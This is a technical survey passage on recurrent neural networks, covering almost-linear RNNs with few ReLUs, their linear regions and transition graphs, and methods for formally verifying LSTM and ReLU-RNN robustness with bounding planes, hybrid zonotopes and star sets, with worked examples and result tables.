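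Finally, Brenner and colleagues drew a graph with one node per symbol and an arrow for each transition between symbols. To build it, they ran the trained network for 100,000 steps, discarded the first 1,000 and recorded which region followed which. A transition too rare to occur in that run would be missing from the graph.

### A network with one ReLU

The smallest case has a single unit, which is a ReLU unit:

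$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} - 2\max(0, h_{t-1}) + 1$$

| Symbol | Region | Update | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $h \le 0$ | $0.5h + 1$ | 2 (virtual) |
| 1 | $h > 0$ | $-1.5h + 1$ | 0.4 (real, unstable) |

Starting from 0.5, the state goes through 0.25, 0.625, 0.063, 0.906, −0.359, 0.820 and −0.230. At first it stays in region 1 and swings more and more widely around the unstable point at 0.4. Once it falls below 0 into region 0, it moves up towards the virtual point at 2 but crosses back into region 1 before reaching it. It settles into a cycle between 6/7 and −2/7. The symbols are five 1s, then alternating 0s and 1s.

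Changing the ReLU's weight from −2 to −3 changes the slope in region 1 to −2.5. The state now stays between −1.5 and 1, and each visit to region 0 leads immediately back to region 1. Over those two steps, a small difference between two trajectories grows by a factor of 1.25. Every cycle is therefore unstable and almost no trajectory settles, so a single ReLU is enough to produce chaos.

Brenner and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the weights, a trajectory approaches a fixed point exactly when its symbols eventually stop changing, and approaches a cycle exactly when they eventually settle into a repeating pattern. If the symbols do neither, the trajectory never becomes periodic.

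The graph contains less information than a finite automaton. In the first network, symbol 1 can lead to either 0 or 1, depending on where the state is in the region, whereas an automaton's table would list only one outcome. Predicting the next symbol therefore requires the affine formulas as well as the graph.

### The Lorenz and Rössler systems

Brenner and colleagues designed these networks to reconstruct a system from measurements of it. The first few units represent the measured variables. Training resets these units to the measured values at regular intervals (every 16 steps for the Lorenz system), because small errors in a chaotic system would otherwise grow until training breaks down. They then run the trained network without further data and test whether its long-run behaviour resembles the system's.

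The trajectories of the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection from 1963, switch irregularly between two lobes. An almost-linear network with 20 units, two of them ReLUs, reproduced this structure and visited only three of the network's four linear regions. Two of these regions contain unstable spirals, one for each lobe. The third lies between them and contains a saddle that sends trajectories to one lobe or the other. With only one ReLU, adding more linear units did not improve the reproduction.

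The Rössler system, a simpler chaotic model from 1976, needed only one ReLU and two linear regions. The state spirals outwards in one region until it crosses into the other, where it makes about half a turn before returning to the first. Both networks closely match piecewise-linear models that other researchers built by hand in 2006.

The regions were also stable across training runs. Over 20 runs, the transition graphs were identical and the fixed points were nearly identical, while networks with ReLUs on every unit divided the space differently each time.

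These minimal networks capture how the parts of each system connect, but not its exact shape or timing. A network with ten ReLUs reproduced the shape of the Rössler system almost perfectly, yet it visited only 45 of its 1,024 possible linear regions and spent 80 percent of its time in four of them.

Results on measured data were more mixed. A network with two ReLUs reproduced a human heartbeat recording using three regions, one of which corresponded to the Q wave, the small dip before the main spike. Nearby trajectories in the network separated at 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 in the recording.

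A network with two ReLUs, trained on brain scans of people doing three cognitive tasks, could not sustain realistic activity for long, so Brenner and colleagues reset it to the data every seven steps. Its four linear regions then matched the stage of the experiment at 78 percent of time points. That figure is somewhat inflated, because they had also trained the ReLU units to predict the stage and assigned regions to stages in whichever way fitted best.

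### Which tasks need nonlinearity

$P$ can be set to any number, including 0, so these networks can also show how much nonlinearity a task needs. Brenner and Koppe (2025) trained them on a range of sequence tasks in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*.

| Task | No ReLUs | With ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | Works well | No significant gain, even with 100 |
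| Repeating eight symbols after 200 steps | Better than chance, but unreliable | One is often enough for perfect recall |
| Adding two marked numbers in a long list | Impossible | One cuts the error by orders of magnitude |
| Applying a rule given by an earlier cue | Chance | One gives near-perfect accuracy |
| Eleven cognitive tasks in one network | Solves two | One improves nearly all of them |
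| Turning commands into sequences of actions | 20 to 30 percent correct | 32 each for reading and writing give over 99.9 percent |

A linear network can't do the addition task because its output is a weighted sum of everything it has read, and the mark is just another input in that sum. A number at a given position therefore contributes the same amount whether or not it is marked, but it should contribute fully if marked and not at all otherwise. A ReLU lets the mark move the state into a different region, where the network treats the number differently. This is a form of gating that doesn't need an LSTM's gates. Brenner and Koppe found it in a network with two ReLUs, whose state drifted steadily through one region and jumped into another only at the marked numbers.

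The film-review network works more like a running total. One eigenvalue is close to 1, so the state along one direction barely decays, much like an LSTM's cell state when the forget gate is nearly 1. Words such as "worst" and "terrible" push the state toward the negative end of this direction, which accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the hidden state. But the network's inputs are pretrained word vectors that already separate good from bad, so the result shows only that combining the words over time needs no nonlinearity.

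In the symbol-copying task, accuracy fell as the number of ReLUs rose and was lowest when every unit was a ReLU. On the eleven cognitive tasks, networks with one to eight ReLUs did best with 20 training examples per task, while fully nonlinear networks did best with 500. Brenner and Koppe attribute the difference to reuse, because related tasks have to share regions when there are few of them. They also caution that real language tasks may mix these mechanisms in more complicated ways.

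### How many regions a set of fixed points needs

The formula for a region's fixed point also gives a lower limit on the number of regions. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, argue as follows. A fixed point in region $\sigma$ must satisfy

$$(I - F_\sigma)h^* = b$$

If $I - F_\sigma$ is invertible, this equation has exactly one solution, so a region contains at most one fixed point. A network that reproduces $Q$ separate fixed points, none of them on a boundary, therefore needs at least $Q$ regions. Since $P$ ReLUs give at most $2^P$ regions, it also needs

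$$P \ge \log_2 Q$$

The one-bit tanh memory has three fixed points, so an almost-linear version needs at least three regions and two ReLUs. The Lorenz system also has three fixed points, so a network that preserves them needs at least as many regions as the one Brenner and colleagues found.

Meeting the limit doesn't guarantee success. Some systems need extra regions without fixed points to carry the state from one place to another, and training may not find a suitable network even if one exists.

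### Shrinking a larger network

Training becomes unreliable when a network has barely enough ReLUs. Tamura and Tanaka therefore start with a larger "parent" network, usually with ten ReLUs, and remove nonlinearity from it. They compute the fixed point of every region that the parent visits and then try replacing individual ReLUs with linear units. Making a ReLU linear removes its boundary, so regions whose symbols differ only in that ReLU's bit merge. They do not allow a merger that would join two regions with different fixed points.

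Suppose a parent has three ReLUs and visits five regions, three of which contain fixed points:

| Parent's region | Fixed point | ReLU 1 made linear | ReLU 2 made linear | ReLU 3 made linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 001 | no | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| 011 | yes | 11 | 01 | 01 |
| 111 | no | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 110 | yes | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Regions left | | 4 | 4 | 3 |

All three changes keep the fixed points in separate regions, but only removing the third ReLU reduces the number of regions to three. Removing another ReLU would leave at most two regions for three fixed points, so the search stops there. The permitted sequences of removals form what Tamura and Tanaka call a reduction tree. Building the tree took a median of 0.2 seconds for parent networks with ten ReLUs and 10.2 seconds for those with 14.

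The tree only relabels regions. Making a ReLU linear also changes the network's dynamics, so the smaller network has to be retrained. Training starts from the parent's weights and replaces each selected ReLU gradually with

$$(1 - a)\max(0, x) + a x$$

as $a$ rises from 0 to 1. Meanwhile, the smaller network learns to match the parent's hidden states and the on or off states of the remaining ReLUs.

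Tamura and Tanaka compared this with training small networks directly, using 30 random starts for each setting. They used two kinds of chaotic system, Chua and Dadras, whose trajectories wind around several centres, and flip-flop tasks, in which the network has to remember the last pulse (+1 or −1) on each of two or three channels. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a minimal network.

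| Task | Direct training | Reduction and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls (5 fixed points) | 23% | 82% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls (7 fixed points) | 3% | 49% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls (9 fixed points) | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras, 4 wings (5 fixed points) | 0% | 15% |
| Flip-flop, 2 bits | 48% | 92% |
| Flip-flop, 3 bits | 29% | 78% |

The gains are large except on the two hardest chaotic systems. Because each attempt at reduction first needs a trained parent, Tamura and Tanaka also compared the expected total amount of training needed to reach a first success. On the two larger Chua systems and both flip-flop tasks, a direct search that used the parent's fixed points to choose its starting size needed 2.7 to 4.3 times as much training as their method.

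A minimal network can still have its fixed points in the wrong places. About 99 percent of the retrained networks' fixed points were close to the correct positions for the 3-scroll Chua system, but only 22 percent were for the Dadras system, where the parent networks were also inaccurate. On the flip-flop tasks, successful networks had all the stable memory states, but only 55 percent of the expected saddles between them on the two-bit task and 41 percent on the three-bit task.

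### What the regions explain

An almost-linear network's regions describe that network exactly and may reveal something about the system that produced its training data, but they don't describe an LSTM trained on the same data. The two networks may not even behave alike. On the heartbeat recording, Brenner and colleagues found that the mismatch between the model's long-run distribution of states and the real one was 3.0 for the almost-linear network and 15.2 for an LSTM. An account of how the almost-linear network reproduces a heartbeat therefore can't explain what the LSTM does.

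Similar behaviour doesn't show that two networks work the same way, since the networks with ReLUs on every unit divided the same system into different regions on each run. The smaller network made from a parent network is a simpler network for the same task, but it also may not work the way its parent does. Retraining changes the weights, and in some of Tamura and Tanaka's Chua examples it also rearranged the transitions between regions.

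The training objective also affects how well these networks reproduce long-run behaviour. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, took almost-linear networks already trained on the Lorenz system and fine-tuned probabilistic versions to assign a higher likelihood to short stretches of data. This improved the likelihood of unseen data but worsened the networks' long-run behaviour, as they became too stable to reproduce the chaos.

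One could instead fit an almost-linear network to an LSTM's own outputs or hidden states. The network's linear regions would then approximately describe the LSTM, but one would have to test how closely the two networks agree, including on inputs outside the training data.

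## Bounding the gates of an LSTM with planes

Training an almost-linear network to imitate an LSTM doesn't guarantee any limit on how far their outputs can differ. Other methods compute bounds on the LSTM's output directly from its equations, and these bounds hold for inputs near a chosen one.

These methods use bounds because an LSTM has smooth activation functions and multiplies values at its gates, so it has no exact linear regions. For example, if both factors of a product equal $z$, the result is $z^2$, which no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce.

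Each LSTM unit computes three such products per step: the forget gate times the old cell state, the input gate times the candidate, and the output gate times the tanh of the new cell state. A network with 32 units that reads four steps computes 384 of them. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, trapped each product between two planes, one that stays below it and one that stays above it over a box of possible values. (Methods based on hybrid zonotopes or star sets can use several pieces instead.)

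### One product on a small box

Consider $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $x$ is the input to the output gate's sigmoid and $y$ is the cell state. Suppose both lie between −1 and 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ and $\tanh(1) = 0.762$, the product is ±0.557 at the two corners with $x = 1$ and ±0.205 at the two with $x = -1$. The following planes enclose it:

$$-0.1x + 0.28y - 0.18 \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; 0.1x + 0.28y + 0.18$$

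| $(x, y)$ | Lower plane | Product | Upper plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.00 | 0.557 | 0.56 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.36 |
| (1, −1) | −0.56 | −0.557 | 0.00 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.36 | −0.205 | −0.20 |
| (0, 0) | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.09 | 0.288 | 0.37 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.174 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0.8) | −0.06 | 0.485 | 0.50 |

Only one of the planes has to be computed. Changing the sign of $y$ changes the sign of the product, so if $U(x, y)$ is a valid upper plane, $-U(x, -y)$ is a valid lower plane. Here the upper plane $0.1x + 0.28y + 0.18$ gives the lower plane $-0.1x + 0.28y - 0.18$.

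Testing a few interior points doesn't prove that the planes are valid everywhere. For any fixed $x$, the gap between the upper plane and the product is smallest either at $y = \pm 1$ or where the two have the same slope in $y$. Checking these places for every $x$ shows that the gap never falls below 0.003, its value at the corner (1, 1).

The two planes enclose a volume of 1.44, whereas a plain interval, which bounds the product between −0.557 and 0.557, encloses 4.45. No pair of bounding planes can enclose much less than 1.44. The upper plane's height must be at least 0.557 at (1, 1) and at least −0.205 at (−1, −1). Its height at the centre is the average of its heights at those two points, so it is at least 0.176. By symmetry, the lower plane's height at the centre is at most −0.176. The gap at the centre is therefore at least 0.352. The volume is this gap multiplied by the box's area of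 4, so it is at least 1.41.

Smaller boxes allow much tighter planes, because a small piece of a curved surface is closer to flat. If $x$ and $y$ range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the smallest possible gap at the centre drops from 0.35 to 0.11.

### From planes to a guarantee

Researchers mostly use these planes to prove robustness, meaning that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a verifier called Prover that works as follows:

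1. Box the input by letting each of its numbers vary by up to $\epsilon$, and compute a range for the two quantities entering each product.
2. Sample points in each product's box and fit the planes by linear programming. The lower plane minimizes its total distance from the product at the sampled points without going above it at any of them.
3. Find the largest violation anywhere in the box and shift the plane by that amount.
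4. Substitute the planes back, step by step, until only the inputs remain.
5. Read off the lowest possible value of the correct answer's score minus each rival's. If every such value is positive, the answer can't change.

Step 3 matters because sampling can miss a violation. Suppose the program samples only the four corners of the worked box. One of its best solutions is the upper plane $0.381y + 0.176$, which is valid at all four. But at (1, 0.85) the plane's value is 0.500, below the product's 0.505. Raising the plane by 0.006 fixes this.

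Ryou and colleagues find the largest violation exactly. It must occur at a corner, at a point along an edge where the difference between the plane and the product has zero slope, or at a point inside the box where that difference has zero slope in both directions. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, they find the interior points by solving a fourth-degree equation in $\sigma(x)$. For $\sigma(x)y$, the form of the forget gate's product, they prove that the largest violation cannot occur inside the box, so they need to check only the edges and corners.

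Their own small example shows how back-substitution works. An LSTM with two units takes one step from an empty memory, on an input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2. Every gate and candidate in unit 1 receives $x$, and every one in unit 2 receives $0.5x + 1$. The goal is to prove that $h_2$ is always greater than $h_1$. The bound therefore needs a lower plane for $h_2$ and an upper plane for $h_1$:

$$h_2 \ge 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09\,o_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14$$

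Here $o$ is the input to the output gate and $c$ is the cell state. Another pair of planes bounds the cell states in terms of $i$ and $g$, the inputs to the input gate and the candidate:

$$c_2 \ge 0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09, \qquad c_1 \le -0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25$$

Substituting these, and then replacing every gate input by its formula in $x$, gives

$$h_2 \ge 0.098x + 0.248, \qquad h_1 \le 0.134x + 0.305$$

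so that $h_2 - h_1$ is at least $-0.036x - 0.057$. This is about −0.10 at $x = 1.2$, so the proof fails. Even so, back-substitution has helped a lot. Comparing the lowest possible $h_2$ with the highest possible $h_1$ would give −0.34, because it would ignore that both depend on the same $x$.

Running the LSTM's equations directly shows that the true minimum is about +0.10, so the network has the property and the proof fails only because the planes are too loose. To tighten them, Prover splits each product's box along its diagonals into four triangles and fits a new plane to samples from each, requiring every plane to be valid on the whole box. It then takes a weighted average of these four planes and the original, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the final bound. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average is also valid. In the example, this raises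 the bound to 0.01, which is enough to prove the property.

### How the methods choose their planes

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, searches for each plane by gradient descent, which is slow. On 16 graphics processors, computing bounds for 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for LSTMs with 14 steps.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with formulas for nine cases, depending on the signs of the box's limits. It represents the possible values as a zonotope, a polytope made of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Each gate product adds one such number to represent the gap between its planes. The gap must be the same everywhere in the box, so the planes must be parallel. On the worked box, the formulas give $0.381y \pm 0.182$, the shifted corner-sampled plane and its mirror image.

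Du and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation. It bounds the sigmoid and tanh separately, then bounds their product. Each stage adds error, and for LSTMs with seven steps the guaranteed perturbation fell from 0.0056 to 0.0031.

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) keeps Cert-RNN's planes and intersects the result with a plain interval. On the worked box, for instance, the upper plane rises to 0.562, although the product never exceeds 0.557. Cutting off this excess narrows the boxes for later products. In a test on movie reviews, the method could prove an LSTM's answer robust for 14.8 percent of inputs, up from 6.8 percent, with no extra running time. For a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a related network with fewer nonlinear functions, the share rose only from 17.4 to 17.8 percent.

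Ko and colleagues' bounds allowed changes to every step of the input at once, and so did some of Ryou and colleagues' experiments. Both came before RNN-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues present as the first certified defence against such changes.

DeepPrism, the verifier of Lin and colleagues, considers the solid between the two planes and the sides of the box, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the box times the gap between the planes at the centre. DeepPrism minimizes

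$$\alpha \cdot \text{height} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{sum}$$

where the height is that central gap and the sum adds up how far each plane's four corners are above or below its centre. The sum stands in for surface area, which would make the problem nonlinear. Lin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.674 after searching for the value that gave the largest average margin.

| Rule on the worked box | Upper plane (rounded) | Volume enclosed |
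|---|---|---|
| Plain interval | 0.557 | 4.45 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.381y + 0.182 | 1.45 |
| Smallest volume (one of several solutions) | 0.1x + 0.281y + 0.176 | 1.41 |
| DeepPrism's objective | 0.154x + 0.154y + 0.249 | 1.99 |

Prover also aims for the smallest volume, but estimates it from samples. Lin and colleagues argue that Prover loses accuracy by choosing the upper and lower planes separately, but this can't explain DeepPrism's better results. DeepPrism's objective is the sum of one term for the upper plane and one for the lower, and no constraint links the two, so solving for both together gives the same planes as solving for each alone.

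The preference for flat planes is a more likely reason. On the worked box, DeepPrism's objective produces planes with smaller slopes but 41 percent more volume than necessary. Back-substitution multiplies any looseness in the bounds on $x$ and $y$ by those slopes, so a flatter plane passes on less of the error from earlier steps. In a network with hundreds of products, this could outweigh the extra volume, though Lin and colleagues did not test it.

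### DeepPrism's results

Lin and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using LSTMs that read each image in pieces, one per step. The table shows the percentage of images that each method verified when every pixel could change by up to 0.012. All three methods used a single pair of planes per product.

| Units | Layers | Steps | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
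|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 128 | 1 | 4 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
| 32 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

With 32 units and four steps, DeepPrism verified 19 to 38 percentage points more images than Prover and took 15 to 22 percent longer. With 128 units, the gain was only seven points.

DeepPrism's gains over Prover were much smaller on speech. On a set of 35 spoken words, DeepPrism verified 46 percent of recordings at the quietest level of added noise, and Prover 44 percent. On spoken digits, the two methods tied at the two quietest levels, and DeepPrism led by two or three percentage points at the others. On movie reviews, its lead ranged from 1 to 11 points.

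Splitting the boxes helped more. DeepPrism uses the same kind of weighted average as Prover's refinement, but Lin and colleagues also tried rectangular pieces. These are the results for the two-layer network, with running times in parentheses in the units of the original table:

| Perturbation | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 9 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97% (14.6) | 97% (18.7) | 97% (28.2) | 97% (38.0) |
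| 0.014 | 72% (16.9) | 93% (19.7) | 95% (33.1) | 96% (38.7) |
| 0.017 | 45% (19.9) | 65% (21.4) | 71% (33.2) | 76% (37.6) |
| 0.020 | 20% (22.1) | 54% (21.7) | 57% (31.7) | 64% (38.4) |

For small perturbations, the finer splits only add time. At a perturbation of 0.020, four rectangles verified far more images than four triangles in about the same time, and 16 rectangles raised the share verified by ten more points but took 77 percent longer. Once the boxes were split, DeepPrism was only slightly better than Prover. The choice of objective therefore matters most when a single pair of planes bounds each product.

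### How looseness builds up

Looseness in the bounds on the cell state carries over from one step to the next. Suppose the forget gate is fixed at 0.95 and each step adds a gap of $g$ to these bounds. The total gap is $3.7g$ after four steps, $6.0g$ after seven and $10.2g$ after 14. In a real LSTM the gap can grow faster, because wider bounds enlarge the boxes over which the next products must be bounded, and larger boxes require looser planes.

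Ko and colleagues' results for 32-unit LSTMs on MNIST show the effect. The certified figure is the average size of the largest change to every pixel that POPQORN could prove harmless. The attack figure is the average size of the change that an attack needed to alter the answer.

| Steps | Certified | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

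The smallest harmful change lies somewhere between the size guaranteed to be safe and the size the attacks needed. The guaranteed size halved as the number of steps rose from 4 to 14, but the attacks needed slightly larger changes, so the bounds had probably become looser rather than the networks more fragile.

Better formulas didn't remove this problem. With one step, Cert-RNN's average guarantee was 23 percent larger than POPQORN's (0.0187 against 0.0152). With seven steps it was only 4 percent larger, although Cert-RNN took about 1.5 hours and POPQORN took 25. Du and colleagues infer from the falling guarantees that LSTMs with fewer layers (in their tests, fewer steps) are more robust, but looser bounds could also make the guarantees fall.

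Ryou and colleagues measured the effect of stacking layers, where each layer reads the hidden states of the one below. At a perturbation of 0.01, Prover with single planes verified 89 percent of images with one layer, 73 percent with two and 65 percent with three. Adjusting the weighted planes removed this decline, giving 91, 92 and 95 percent. It helped much less with longer sequences. With one layer and seven steps, it raised the share verified from 56 percent with single planes to 63 percent.

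### What the bounds explain

A successful proof covers every input in the box, including untested ones. Fidelity measured on samples can't provide that. But the proof holds only around one input, for one sequence length and one perturbation size, and a different input needs new planes.

The planes also don't identify the network's computation. In the worked box, the same product has several valid pairs of planes with quite different slopes. Prover adjusts its planes to suit the property being proved, so their coefficients partly depend on that property. An LSTM that counts symbols and one that has memorized its training strings could satisfy the same bounds around a given input.

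Ko et al. and Du et al. come closer to an explanation by computing a certified bound for each word separately. The bound is how much the word can change with the answer proven to stay the same, and they treat the words with the smallest bounds as the most important to the answer. In one comment that an LSTM correctly labelled toxic, "stupid" had one of the smallest bounds, at 0.0178.

However, the harmless opening word "this" had a bound of 0.0183, and the bounds rose almost steadily to 0.0564 for the last word of the comment. Ryou and colleagues found the same rise across the pieces of MNIST images and attribute it to approximation error, since an error at the first step passes through every later one. Ko and colleagues found it in sequences of pen strokes and suggest that later strokes matter less to the shape of a digit. Both explanations could be true, and we can't separate the effect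 of a word's importance from that of its position using the bounds alone.

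## Covering an LSTM's behaviour with a union of polytopes

Several smaller polytopes can follow a curved surface more closely than the single convex solid enclosed by a pair of planes, which can't bend with the surface. In 2025, Glunt and colleagues used 681 polytopes to cover what a small LSTM does in one step.

The polytopes have to contain the network's graph, meaning the set of all pairs of an input and its output. For example, the graph of ReLU for inputs between −1 and 1 is two line segments, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An LSTM's graph is curved, so polytopes can only over-approximate it.

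### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope is a compact way to write a union of many polytopes. Like the zonotopes in Cert-RNN, it consists of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number, or factor. Continuous factors can take any value between −1 and 1, while two-valued factors must be exactly −1 or 1. The factors must also satisfy a set of linear equations:

$$Z = \{\, z_0 + G\xi + H\beta \;:\; A\xi + B\beta = d,\;\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1,\;\; \beta_j \in \{-1, 1\} \,\}$$

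Here $z_0$ is the centre, the columns of $G$ and $H$ are the fixed vectors, $\xi$ contains the continuous factors, and $\beta$ contains the two-valued factors. Each choice of $\beta$ gives one polytope, which is empty if no $\xi$ satisfies the equations.

With one factor of each kind and no equations, $x = \xi + 3\beta$ gives the interval from −4 to −2 when $\beta = -1$ and the interval from 2 to 4 when $\beta = 1$. Without equations, all the pieces are shifted copies of each other. Equations allow different shapes, such as the two segments of the ReLU graph:

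$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi_2 - \xi_1), \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \xi_2)$$
$$\xi_1 + \xi_3 + \beta = -1, \qquad \xi_2 + \xi_4 - \beta = -1$$

When $\beta = -1$, the last equation forces $\xi_2$ to be −1, so $y$ is 0 and $x$ runs from −1 to 0. When $\beta = 1$, the other equation forces $\xi_1$ to be −1, so $x$ and $y$ are equal and run from 0 to 1.

If $\beta$ could take any value between −1 and 1, the same formulas would fill the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* makes its triangles by turning two-valued factors into continuous ones in this way.

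With $n$ two-valued factors, a hybrid zonotope can describe up to $2^n$ polytopes. The parity network unrolled over 20 steps has 524,288 linear regions, but only 19 of its ReLU units can be either on or off depending on the input, so 19 two-valued factors are enough to describe its graph exactly. The description is short, but checking whether the set contains an unsafe output requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, and in the worst case the solver has to try every combination of the factors' values.

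### Breaking an LSTM into functions of one variable

The number of pieces needed to cover a function directly grows exponentially with its number of variables. One step of an LSTM with five units and one input depends on 11 variables: the input, five hidden-state entries and five cell-state entries. Dividing the range of each into ten parts would give $10^{11}$ boxes. Glunt and colleagues avoid this growth by functional decomposition, which rewrites the update using only affine functions and functions of one variable.

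The LSTM's equations for the gates and the candidate already have this form, since each applies a sigmoid or tanh to an affine sum. The paper's printed decomposition omits the line $o_t = \sigma(a^o)$, which computes the output gate from its affine sum $a^o$, although a later line uses $o_t$.

Products still depend on two variables. The method replaces each one with a quarter of the difference of two squares:

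$$uv = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u + v)^2 - (u - v)^2\right]$$

In the first step of the one-unit LSTM from the start of the report, the input gate is 0.881 and the candidate is 0.964. Their sum is 1.845 and their difference is −0.083. The squares are 3.404 and 0.007, and a quarter of the difference between them is 0.849, which is the product. The remaining stages are then

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(i_t + \tilde{c}_t)^2 - (i_t - \tilde{c}_t)^2\right]$$
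$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(o_t + \tanh(c_t))^2 - (o_t - \tanh(c_t))^2\right]$$

The forget gate's product, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, can stay as it is because the experiment fixes the old cell state, and multiplying by a constant is affine. If the old cell state could vary, each unit would need two more squares.

The only curved functions left are tanh and the square, and short flat strips can cover both. Over an interval of width $w$, the graph of the square lies at most $w^2/4$ below the straight line joining its endpoints. A gate value between 0 and 1 and a candidate between −1 and 1 have a sum and a difference between −1 and 2. Dividing that range into 15 parts of width 0.2 gives strips 0.01 high, which determine the product to within 0.005. Doubling the number of strips would reduce this margin to a quarter.

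The gates in this network don't need this approximation because they use the "hard sigmoid", which is 0 below −2.5, 1 above 2.5 and a straight line in between. Ordinary sigmoid gates would also need strips.

Finally, the method combines all the small graphs into one set, adds equations that make each function's input equal the output of the stage before it, and keeps only the coordinates for the network's input and output. An earlier paper, *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023), showed how to turn a list of polytopes, each given by its corners, into a single hybrid zonotope.

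The decomposition of a five-unit LSTM has more than 100 scalar quantities, so Glunt and colleagues wrote algorithms to produce it from the formulas. The algorithms also remove duplicates. In $\sin x + \sin^2 x$, for example, covering the two sines separately would let them take different values for the same $x$, making the result looser as well as larger. The LSTM's decomposition had no duplicates.

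### The 681-piece cover

Glunt and colleagues trained the five-unit LSTM to predict each value of a sine wave from the one before. The wave repeated every 200 steps and had a little random noise added. They then fixed the hidden and cell states at their values after 800 steps, let the next input range from −1.14 to 1.14, and covered the resulting graph with polytopes.

The hybrid zonotope has 8,841 continuous factors, 4,295 two-valued factors and 4,615 equations. The two-valued factors have $2^{4295}$ possible combinations, but only 681 satisfy the equations, and each of these gives one polytope.

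So few combinations of pieces are possible largely because only one number, the input, varies. As it changes, a new combination appears when one of the decomposition's 45 nonlinear functions (15 gates, 10 tanhs and 20 squares) passes from one piece to the next. The number of combinations therefore grows roughly with the total number of pieces across the functions, rather than with the product of each function's number of pieces, though looseness in the strips allows some extra combinations. Many more would be possible if the hidden state and cell state could vary too.

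The cover is guaranteed to hold for every input in the range, but only for one step from one memory, so it would have to be recomputed for the next step. Following a range of memories through several steps would also require a wider range for the cell state than the paper's −1 to 1.

Fixing the memory also makes most of the input range unlikely. After 800 steps the wave has completed four cycles and is back near 0, so in normal use the next input would be close to 0. Most of the cover therefore describes how the network would react to a sudden jump in the input.

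Glunt and colleagues plot the cover with sampled outputs inside it, but they do not quantify its tightness or report a running time. The cover also uses 681 polytopes for one step of five units, which is a lot to read.

### Following ReLU networks exactly over several steps

A ReLU recurrent network is piecewise linear, so a hybrid zonotope can exactly describe its reachable set, which is the set of all states the network can reach from a given set of starting states. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, each ReLU that could be on or off adds one two-valued factor, four continuous factors and three equations, so the description grows linearly with the number of such units.

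The paper's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs and dampers. A network with four memory units models the carts, and a second network, with eight memory units, controls them. Over five steps, only nine ReLUs could be either on or off, so nine two-valued factors gave the exact set. Keeping only two of these factors gave a larger set that contained the exact one.

The method can also work backwards from an unsafe region to find all the starting states that end there, because it stores each starting state together with the state it leads to. These results are exact for the two networks, but the first network only approximates the carts' physics.

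Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, keep a list of separate polytopes instead. They write each one as a star set, which is a centre plus fixed vectors whose multipliers satisfy linear inequalities:

$$\{\, z_0 + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}$$

At each step, the method applies the recurrent weights to every star and adds the set of possible new inputs. If a ReLU's input can have either sign within a star, the method splits the star in two. Each star in the final list therefore comes from one activation pattern. With $n$ hidden units and $p$ outputs, there can be up to $2^{Tn+p}$ stars after $T$ steps.

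Tran and colleagues tested this on a small speaker-recognition network. They used 25 inputs, each a list of 40 numbers repeated at every step, and let every number change by up to 0.01. These are the results for the input that produced the most stars:

| Steps | Stars | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 34 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 377 | 19.17 |
| 20 | 4,181 | 377.53 |

All four counts are Fibonacci numbers, spaced five apart in the sequence, so the count grows about 1.6-fold per step. If the pattern continued, 40 steps would need about 63 million stars. Yet for ten of the 25 inputs, one star was enough even at 20 steps, which means every permitted change stayed within a single linear region. At 20 steps, the method was on average about ten times as fast as an exact tool that unrolls the network.

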